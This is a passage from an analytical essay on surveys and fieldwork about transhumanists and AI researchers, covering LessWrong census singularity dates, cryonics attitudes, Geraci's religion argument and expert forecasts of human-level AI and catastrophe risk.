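The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes directed, polled its website's readers in 2009 and 2013. The first poll is mainly useful as a warning, because its software showed each statement's share of all the agreement rather than the percentage of respondents who agreed with it. If everyone agreed with all ten statements in a poll, such software would give each one 10%. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) announced that only 6% of respondents agreed that a singularity was certain before the middle of the century, and welcomed their scepticism. Treder withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out what the figures measured.

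The 2013 poll is much more informative, although Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, doesn't give the number of respondents. Almost half of the readers polled supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. These rounded shares account for everyone, so few readers can have supported only singularitarianism. About a third of the transhumanists were indifferent or hostile to singularitarianism.

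Supporters of singularitarianism disagreed about what it meant. The poll repeated the 2007 statement about cataclysmic change, with the date moved to 2050. Only 52% of singularitarians agreed with it, compared with 31% of everyone else. The other 48% may have expected a later date or a gentler change, or disliked the wording. Hughes adds that singularitarians didn't necessarily think the singularity would be good, since some were sure that every version except their own would be a disaster.

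According to Hughes, many transhumanists dismissed the singularity as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture". The left was also suspicious because some of the idea's libertarian supporters expected the singularity to solve inequality and global warming, which made present-day politics seem pointless. Among technoprogressives, who want democratic government to make new technology safe and share its benefits, 40% were indifferent or opposed. But 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Hughes suggests that a sudden break with the existing order has long appealed to revolutionaries.

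Hughes is a technoprogressive and thought people overrated the chance of a hard takeoff. His institute's website probably attracted readers who agreed with him, so the poll may exaggerate hostility to the singularity among transhumanists generally. The poll is still good evidence that a sizeable group of committed transhumanists wanted nothing to do with the singularity.

### LessWrong's singularity dates

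*LessWrong* users have run a census of the site in most years since 2009. It includes a question about the year by which respondents think the singularity will occur, but does not specify which of the term's several meanings applies.

| Census | Respondents | Median singularity year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | 58 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 69 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 17 |
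| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 16 |

The move from 2067 to 2080 may mean very little. In 2011 the middle half of the answers ran from 2050 to 2150. Even in a random sample, the median of 166 such widely spread answers would typically be off by six or seven years. Some readers suspected that an earlier question mentioning the year 2100 had led people to give later dates. But the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who ran the census, had changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

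The later drop is far too large to be chance. Most of it happened between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 first quartile. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation, but the respondents had also changed. The census had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 186 in 2022. In *2022 Survey Results*, only 45 people said they had taken an earlier census. The totals don't show how much of the drop came from people revising their forecasts and how much from different people answering.

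The 2011 answers don't fit the old jibe that enthusiasts put the singularity just early enough to save their own lives. The median respondent was 25 and would have been 94 in 2080. The jibe fits the 2024 answers better, since the median respondent was 31 and would be 47 in 2040, but by then there were also better reasons to expect rapid progress.

The medians leave out respondents who gave no date. In 2024 there were 78 of these among the 279 respondents, and some of them may expect no singularity at all. If all 78 meant "never", the median for the whole sample would lie between 2040 and 2060. The mean is much less reliable than the median. When the organiser removed eight answers that were in the past or later than the year 3000, the mean fell from 2677 to 2062, while the median stayed at 2040.

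The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual work that human experts do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median date for the singularity, and 31 of the 425 people who answered gave a year that had already arrived. The gap suggests that many respondents didn't expect a hard takeoff, at least not one that began as soon as AI matched experts. This isn't conclusive, because comparing medians doesn't show how many people gave the same year for both.

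LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of the site's polls, lists another census, which opened in December 2025, but by mid-February 2026 the index had no results from it.

### Catastrophe

Respondents to the *LessWrong* census worry about disaster much more than one would expect from the Terasem figures. In 2024 their median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 30%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 10% to about 65%. The question covers any disaster that kills more than 90% of humanity, including wars and pandemics, so the 30% isn't an estimate of the risk from AI alone.

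The 2023 figure is ambiguous because the question's label named the catastrophe, while the text referred to the chance that humanity would avoid one. The median answer was 65%, which means a 65% chance of catastrophe if respondents went by the label, or 35% if they went by the text. The organiser corrected the question for 2024, and the new median suggests that most people had gone by the text in 2023.

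Terasem's figure for extinction, 3.7%, is lower partly because respondents could choose only one answer. Someone who thought a singularity was 50% likely and extinction 30% likely would choose "singularity", so a poll of a thousand people with exactly that opinion would record nobody predicting extinction.

### Cryonics, experience and gender

Most census respondents doubt that cryonics will work, but many are interested in it anyway. In 2024, 13 of 262 respondents (5%) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 20% wanted to sign up but hadn't got around to it, 36% were still considering it, and 30% didn't want it. The median estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was 10%.

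The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* gives the question behind such estimates, which asks for the chance that an average person frozen today will one day return to life, assuming no catastrophe destroys civilisation first. Without this assumption, the estimates would be lower. In 2011 one reader who was almost certain that cryonics worked in principle answered about 3%, because they counted all the disasters that might come first.

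In 2016, 252 of 1,766 people named *LessWrong*'s interest in cryonics as one of their major frustrations with the site, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*.

In both the 2012 and 2013 surveys, Alexander found that veterans of the site were less confident than newcomers that cryonics would work, but more likely to have signed up for it. In 2013 veterans gave it a 15% chance on average and newcomers gave it 21%, yet 13% of the veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had. Alexander's explanation was that veterans had learned to take a good bet even when it would probably fail. If revival is worth $1 million to you and cryonics costs $50,000, a 15% chance is worth $150,000, so signing up makes sense.

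*LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a reader who separated the veterans who had signed up for cryonics from those who hadn't. Those who had signed up gave it a 26% chance of working, compared with 12% among the rest. The veterans who had signed up were therefore more hopeful than the newcomers, but a larger number of doubters lowered the veterans' average. Newcomers had also had less time to do the paperwork. Alexander may be right that the site changed how people bet, but the figures can be explained without that.

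Gwern then pooled 3,920 answers from 2009 to 2014 and used the points that people earn from other readers' votes as one measure of experience. Those points had almost no correlation with willingness to sign up (0.06) or with the estimated chance of success (−0.04). The correlation between estimated chance and willingness to sign up was 0.27, which is modest given that the decision supposedly depends on the estimate.

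Comparing men's and women's views is harder because so few women answered. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* reports 972 men and 92 women, and says the percentage of women had tripled since 2009, which implies that about five women answered the first census. In 2024 only 23 respondents gave their sex at birth as female. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 23 people could be off by about 20 points either way. The Terasem survey had roughly 80 women. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points, but Pellissier did not choose them at random.

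### How far self-selection could move the figures

The effect of self-selection depends on how much likelier one kind of person is to respond. Suppose a share *s* of respondents gave some answer, and people with that answer were *r* times as likely as others to take the survey. The true share in the group is then

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

The table shows what each result would be if the people who gave that answer had been twice or half as likely to respond.

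| Answer | Respondents | If twice as likely | If half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much greater intelligence would be good (2004–05) | 92% | 85% | 96% |
| Would consider uploading (2004–05) | 78% | 64% | 88% |
| Religious or spiritual (2004–05) | 24% | 14% | 39% |
| Male (2007) | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| Expect cataclysmic change by 2040 (2007) | about 33% | 20% | 50% |
| Humans and posthumans can share a society (2007) | 46% | 30% | 63% |
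| Theist (Mormon association, 2010) | 77% | 63% | 87% |
| Predict a singularity (Terasem, 2012) | 56.5% | 39% | 72% |
| Transhumanists cool or hostile to singularitarianism (2013) | about 33% | 20% | 50% |
| Signed up for cryonics (*LessWrong*, 2024) | 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Uneven response rates don't overturn the lopsided results. Most members of the World Transhumanist Association surely thought greater intelligence would be good, and most were men. But a fairly mild imbalance in who responded is enough to turn Terasem's majority for a singularity into a minority. *LessWrong*'s median date is less sensitive to such an imbalance. If everyone who expected a singularity by 2040 had been twice as likely as others to answer in 2024, the corrected median would still fall before 2060.

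A twofold imbalance is plausible. In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached *LessWrong*'s front page, which can't be true of its readers in general, and 41% had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Publicity also affects who responds. In 2023 the organiser tracked responses daily and found that a mention on two podcasts brought in about as many people as a banner on the site's front page. If more podcast listeners respond one year than the next, the census could show a change of opinion even if nobody has changed their mind.

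*LessWrong* could reduce the problem by surveying a random sample of registered accounts and following up with people who don't reply. That would still miss readers without accounts, who were 16.5% of respondents in 2024 and are probably a larger share of all readers. There is no similar list of transhumanists in general to sample from, because many of them never joined any group.

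## What have interviews and fieldwork among transhumanists found?

In the World Transhumanist Association's surveys, 78% of respondents said they would consider uploading, but there was no way to ask them follow-up questions. Researchers who interview transhumanists or spend months with them can ask what they picture and how often they think about it. Most of these researchers have studied people who hope to escape death, and they often describe lives more ordinary than the movement's books suggest.

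### Immortalists in the United States

For *On Not Dying* (2020), Farman studied people who want to live indefinitely through cryonics, research on ageing or artificial intelligence. He also studied funeral homes, insurance companies and lawyers, who help decide when a person counts as dead. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki writes in *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review in Public Books, that many transhumanists call a frozen person "deanimated" rather than dead, because the brain may still hold the information that made up the mind.

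In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, Langford calls Farman's book more an analysis of secular ideas about death than an ethnography of cryonics. The book is therefore better evidence about what immortalists' ideas imply than about daily life at cryonics facilities.

Some immortalists act out situations that may never arise. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* gives an eyewitness account of a 2007 mock trial organised by Terasem, the movement that later paid for Pellissier's survey. Experts including Minsky and More testified about an imaginary scenario, with no plaintiff or defendant. The trial was held at one of a series of meetings on the rights of "futuristic persons".

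Cohen (2021) did doctoral fieldwork in Scottsdale, Arizona, with People Unlimited, an immortalist group, and Alcor, a cryonics company. He also studied people who attend RAADfest, a yearly festival in Las Vegas against ageing and death. He found that immortalists can claim to be physically immortal already while still working towards immortality. A questionnaire would be a poor way to record this, since someone who ticks "I will live forever" could be predicting it or resolving to achieve it.

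Jenny Huberman's *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars* (2021) uses ideas that anthropologists developed in small non-Western societies. As Farman summarises it, transhumanists imagine a world like that of the Ojibwa, an Indigenous people of North America who count many powerful non-human beings as persons. In such a world, robots and software could be family. This is mainly evidence about the societies transhumanists hope to create, and less about how they treat their present relatives.

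### Russian and Mormon transhumanists

Anya Bernstein's *Freeze Die Come to Life* (2015) describes Russians who freeze the dead, hope for mind uploading and lobby their government to fund research on ageing. Anthropologists had previously treated cryonics as an American preoccupation. In a later book, Bernstein traces the Russians' ideas to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian and Orthodox Christian who wanted science to make people immortal and then resurrect everyone who had ever lived.

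Many of the Russian transhumanists reject the individualism common among their American counterparts, according to Public Books. Some also want a distinctively Russian project that would restore the scientific prestige of the early space age. Libertarian politics is therefore particular to some transhumanist groups, although the Extropians made it seem essential to transhumanism.

Bialecki studied the Mormon Transhumanist Association by joining in its activities and talking to members. He described his first year of work in a talk to the association, *Doubt, hope, and speculation*. Members met online and at conferences rather than living in one place, and they also brought the group's ideas into their homes and church meetings. They included lifelong Mormons, converts and ex-Mormons, as well as people whose only connection with Mormonism was the association.

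Bialecki's best example of what fieldwork adds concerns women. Megan Leveridge, a doctoral student, had argued from a film and other texts that transhumanism follows a patriarchal logic, and she cited the Mormon group as an example. Bialecki agreed that women were underrepresented in the group, but several sat on its board, and many members sympathised with the campaign to ordain women in the Mormon church. He didn't claim that these members represented the rest, but their politics would have been hard to predict from the group's theology alone.

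Bialecki said it was hard to describe people to themselves, because they already knew whatever he got right and anything new to them was probably wrong. Unlike respondents to an anonymous questionnaire, though, members could correct him if he misread them.

### Death, suffering and curiosity

*Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, reports interviews with 14 transhumanists and 9 outsiders, mostly in science and technology. Jeffrey gives the total as 25, so her categories leave out two people. The interviews took place over Zoom between the summers of 2021 and 2022 and averaged about 90 minutes.

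One transhumanist, who was hostile to religion, told Jeffrey that people had invented reasons why death is good because they had no alternative, but that even the dying "would like to live a bit longer". Moravec, the roboticist who spoke to the Extropians in 1994, thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". That is a scholar's complaint, and curiosity clearly draws some people to transhumanism. Bialecki understood, for example, that the Mormon association had begun as a reading group on American pragmatist philosophy.

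Other transhumanists care more about suffering. At a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in March 2016, a speaker told an audience of about 60, mostly young men, that technology should phase out unpleasant experience in all sentient beings. He had a very low opinion of the present but was optimistic about the future, and he urged the audience to do more than write journal articles.

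Hope and fear can come from the same belief. In July 2010, Roko suggested on *LessWrong* that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it, because the threat could bring forward the end of everyone else's suffering. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had psychologically harmed at least some readers. The episode shows that the idea could frighten people, but nobody counted how many it did. Farman reports that Bernstein found a similar mixture of hope and fear in Russia, where people sought endless life while preoccupied with extermination and the end of the world.

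Doubt is common too. A science communicator, whom Jeffrey classed as an outsider, would be very surprised if nobody had cured ageing by 2500, but was certain that no pill would make anyone immortal by 2045. They expected a patchwork of imperfect treatments, tried first on people with severe illnesses such as lung fibrosis. Each treatment might keep a patient alive long enough for the next. The communicator also admitted that it "could just not work".

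### "A lot of talk"

Jeffrey mainly wanted to know whether transhumanist visions affect research. A well-known transhumanist academic told her that the movement of the 1990s had been "a lot of talk". The academic said that students had time to argue on mailing lists until they had to finish their doctorates or start companies, and that it was now sad to go back to the Extropians' list. An engineer from outside the movement complained that philosophers could sit on their backsides and that even Kurzweil ought to get out and try something.

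Jeffrey asked the leader of one transhumanist group what their advocacy involved from day to day. The leader mentioned advising other groups and running a dietary supplement business. The rest was mostly healthy living: intermittent fasting, going to the gym about four times a week, sleeping seven and a half hours, prayer and meditation. Kurzweil's books end with intelligence filling the universe, but this routine differs very little from that of other health-conscious people.

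The transhumanists Jeffrey met disagreed about what counted as transhumanist technology, and one included vaccines and gender-affirming surgery. James MacFarlane, who has studied transhumanism as a social movement, finds a much more ambitious idea in the work of FM-2030, an Iranian-American futurist who helped popularise the word "transhuman". FM-2030 expected technological transhumans to replace ordinary humans, and posthumans to replace transhumans. Vaccination does not fit easily into that sequence. Jeffrey argues that transhumanists who claim such ordinary or older technologies as their own give their movement a longer history than it has.

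She concludes that transhumanism is too fragmented, and its goals too distant, to have shaped technology much. This is plausible for the daily work of engineers but less convincing for funding, because she couldn't get interviews with investors or policymakers, and records of Thiel's and Tallinn's donations show that people from these circles funded AI companies. Her findings about AI may also have dated, since the interviews ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT. She had planned to concentrate on AI but broadened the project because the transhumanists she met had so many other interests.

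Jeffrey recruited transhumanists partly by asking each one to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Of the 26 transhumanists she approached, 14 took part, compared with 9 of the 27 outsiders. Most of the people she interviewed were middle-aged or older white men.

A sample like this is good for discovering that a view exists. If one transhumanist in five held some opinion, the chance that at least one of 14 people picked at random would hold it is

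1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96.

The chance of interviewing at least one person who holds a given opinion falls to about 51% if one in twenty people hold it, so Jeffrey could easily have missed rare views. Fourteen interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a view is than for finding that it exists. Three people told her that transhumanism had helped them through a crisis of religious faith. If all three were among the 14, the share is 21%, but even with random selection the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%. Snowball sampling makes the estimate even less reliable, since religious transhumanists probably know and recommend one another.

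### Geraci's argument that the singularity is apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the best-known case that belief in the singularity is religious. He calls the belief Apocalyptic AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) starts from three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. His ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

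In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) sets out a short list of parallels. He then looks for the same pattern in popular science, mainly in two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

| Ancient apocalypticism | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | The body makes minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| God will soon intervene, as part of a fixed plan | Evolution and technology will inevitably bring a singularity soon |
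| God establishes a new kingdom, free of evil | Minds live in a virtual world, and intelligence spreads through the universe |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| The dead rise | Computers simulate the dead, and the copies are as good as the originals |

Geraci holds that these beliefs come from the Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture, rather than merely resembling them. His main support is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to be sacred. Shinto priests have blessed new factory robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. If cultures with different religions view robots differently, religion probably plays some part in both views.

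Geraci also argues that transhumanist groups function as religions. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists do this constantly, and they also form communities and find purpose in a future beyond ordinary human life.

Geraci argues that people should openly debate the religious content of these ideas because the ideas affect public life. He points to Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and whose first graduate programme drew more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same dream of escaping the body among Moravec's and Kurzweil's present-day successors.

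### Does the argument work?

The parallels are real in those books but less clear in the lives of people who work with robots. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec used to work, many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's claims or Kurzweil's. In a survey that Geraci promoted on a hobbyists' website, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. But the sample was self-selected, and those readers may not have believed what they read.

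Jeffrey's case that transhumanism descends from religion is stronger in some places than others. The Russian tradition clearly has a religious origin, since Fedorov was a devout Christian who wanted science to carry out the resurrection. A religious origin is also plausible for the word "transhumanism". Jeffrey cites the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who argues that Julian Huxley took ideas from his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, and removed the religion. Huxley seems to have first used the word in a 1951 lecture, six years before the essay usually credited with introducing it.

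The wish to live forever is much weaker evidence because people in many cultures have had it. The hero of the Epic of Gilgamesh went looking for immortality long before anyone wrote the Book of Revelation. Geraci's comparison covers only one other country, and he says nobody knows how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there.

Even if the forecasts certainly descended from religious ideas, that wouldn't show they are false. People prayed for cures for centuries before doctors had antibiotics. Geraci says his concern about influence applies whether or not the predictions are accurate, but critics who call the singularity a "TechnoRapture" often seem to think the name refutes it. The resemblance does justify some caution, because a promise of eternal life will attract people whether or not it is true, so the number of believers is weak evidence that it is true.

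Believers can also reply that they change their minds when the evidence changes. The median singularity date in *LessWrong*'s census moved from 2080 to 2040 as AI improved, though the respondents changed too. Religious groups also revise dates, but for different reasons. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by March 1844. When that did not happen, many of his followers recalculated from scripture and settled on 22 October. A forecaster on *LessWrong* can point to what machines have learned to do and say what evidence would justify a later date. This defence fits Kurzweil less well, because he has kept to 2045 since 2005.

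Whether transhumanism counts as a religion also depends largely on how religion is defined. Chidester's definition is so broad that it could cover a campaign for animal rights or a medical committee debating gene editing. A definition that requires gods or worship would exclude most transhumanists. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, admits in a book Jeffrey quotes that transhumanism resembles religion because it offers a comprehensive view of life and history. But he says it has no scriptures, rituals or prophets, and that it relies on human action rather than on powers beyond human control. His last point is weaker, since Kurzweil treats exponential progress as more or less unstoppable.

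Farman thinks Geraci's approach misses what is new. In *Response to Langford's review of On Not Dying*, Farman argues that secular thought is its own set of ideas and practices, not a disguised form of Christianity. On this view, secular science left people with old questions about death and the purpose of the universe, and transhumanists try to answer them with technology. This explains why their answers can sound religious even when they sincerely deny being religious.

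Mormon transhumanists don't fit either account well. Bialecki told them that, according to the anthropology of the time, they shouldn't exist, because researchers thought transhumanism grew where religious authority had withdrawn. Yet members moved easily between the language of their church and the language of technology. Farman reports that Bialecki, in his later book, says Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme" because Mormons already believed that people could become gods, and some now expect technology to help.

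## What have AI researchers expected?

Few AI researchers have belonged to a transhumanist group, so their forecasts help show whether anyone but enthusiasts expects superintelligence. Polls of AI researchers go back to 1972. The respondents and wording varied between polls, so a change in the predicted date doesn't always mean that researchers changed their minds.

### The first polls

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported the earliest known poll in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. One respondent expected computers with "intelligence at adult human level" in 10 years, while 17 said 20 years, 19 said 50 years and 25 said more than 50. Müller and Bostrom give these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are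 probably numbers of people.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Some computer scientists therefore took the danger seriously 19 years before the Extropians list opened.

These forecasts were cautious for their time. In an account by Moravec that Open Philanthropy quotes, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By contrast, Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the 1972 forecasts had not yet failed. This matches the figures above, where 44 of the 62 had said 50 years or more.

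In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark 50 years since the workshop that launched AI research as a field. The audience included many prominent researchers, all the surviving members of the original workshop and a group of graduate students. They voted on the earliest date by which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) said never, another 50 said more than 50 years, and nine said within 25 years.

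The wording probably explains much of this pessimism, because "every other aspect" could include feelings or a sense of humour. On the same day, only 14% of 110 voters said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Some of the audience must have believed a machine could simulate thought but not everything else about human intelligence.

Two small conference polls followed. In 2009, 21 people estimated when AI would pass three different tests, using paper forms that weren't anonymous. In 2011, 35 people, 41% of those asked, answered an anonymous poll at another conference. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Both groups were so small that a few different respondents could have moved either result by years.

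### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The 2012–2013 survey was much larger, with 170 answers from 549 invitations. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that HLMI, defined here as a machine able to do most human jobs, would exist by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only seven people said the chance would never reach 50%.

The groups disagreed more about what would happen after HLMI than about when it would arrive.

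| Group | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

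The overall 18% for an existential catastrophe is an average across everyone who answered, so the group with the most answers has the most influence on it. The group means nearly reproduce it:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 17%.

The missing point may come from people who skipped the question. If the four groups count equally, the average is (18 + 24 + 6 + 8)/4 = 14%. If each group counts in proportion to the number of people invited, the Greek association counts most and the average falls to about 12%. All three calculations use the same answers. None of the averages represents AI researchers as a whole, because the four groups aren't a cross-section of the field. The 6% and 8% are better guides to the opinion of mainstream technical researchers than any of the averages.

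*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the survey on similar grounds, adding that specialists in general AI might be expected to predict its early arrival. These specialists gave a large share of the answers, which matters a good deal for the risk figures but less for the dates, since the most-cited authors' median date was only ten years later than the specialists'.

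Some answers are also hard to reconcile. The first question asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people (17.8%) chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven people thought HLMI would never reach a 50% probability. More than 20 respondents therefore seem to have misread one of the questions, or to have given dates for something they thought no research could produce.

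### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, rather than selecting people for attending a conference on general AI, as some earlier surveys had. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that 1,634 people were contacted in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019.

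| Survey | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts used "HLMI" for a far more capable system than Müller and Bostrom did, one that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. A machine that did most jobs as well as an ordinary employee would meet only the older definition. The move from Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to 2061 therefore doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

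The date researchers forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom mention that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. If researchers had still answered 45 years in 2023, as they did in 2016, their date would have been 2068.

AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, which could have changed the mix of opinions. But respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the drop. The 2019 survey allowed a more direct test because it included some of the 2016 respondents. Their predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

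### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of some questions, so large differences between the groups' answers must come mostly from the questions rather than the people.

Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. This gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still looks real, because even the second group's forecast is sooner than the 2022 forecast, which combined both formats.

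An even larger gap appeared between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts called full automation of labour. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job.

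Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People who got the question about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Picturing a surgeon may make the obstacles to automation more vivid than the phrase "every task" does. The question about tasks also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations didn't.

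80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* contains another pair of figures that seem inconsistent. Researchers gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though HLMI would include that ability. The first figure is an average of everyone's forecasts and the second is a median, so they could differ somewhat even if everyone was consistent. But a fivefold difference suggests that many respondents gave inconsistent forecasts.

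For a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years. The 2023 survey therefore produced estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years for roughly the same thing, and only the 24-year estimate became widely known. Its confidence interval doesn't account for the effect of choosing a different question.

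### An intelligence explosion and human extinction

AI Impacts also asked about a modern version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Researchers were much more doubtful when asked for a forecast. In 2023 their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also said 10% for two years, although their HLMI was a less capable machine that would have to improve more to reach that level. Researchers' doubts about a hard takeoff have hardly changed, even though their expected dates for HLMI have moved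 a good deal.

AI Impacts also repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes, but worded the worst option as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022, and 38% of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, but they did not consider an extremely bad outcome more likely than before.

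The survey also included direct questions about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave this a chance of at least 10%. The share was 47% when the question covered any advance in AI, and 51% when it covered only cases where people couldn't control the AI. The narrower question should have produced the lower figure, since an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The four-point difference could still be chance, as its standard error is about 2.4 points.

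"Disempowerment" is also vague. Respondents could disagree about whether a world run by machines, in which people live comfortably, counts as severe disempowerment. Headlines that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out this ambiguity.

A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarise, used a different threshold. In it, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group, about 5%, took part.

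Researchers can take these risks seriously and still think the public discussion is confused. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016.

### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought that asking researchers for probabilities hid the uncertainty and variety of their views. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 answers.

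Only 3.4% of the written answers named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues offer as a corrective to the attention that risk gets. The figure is low partly because they sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Several related worries had their own categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these account for up to 12% of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

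The result is also compatible with the AI Impacts figures. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The question didn't define AGI or mention a date, so some of the 51% may expect it centuries from now.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by 24 senior researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two thirds academics (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, overstates this result, because the 475 people who chose to answer may not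 represent the field. The question was also about methods, so someone who expects a new technique to bring AGI within five years would belong to the 76%.

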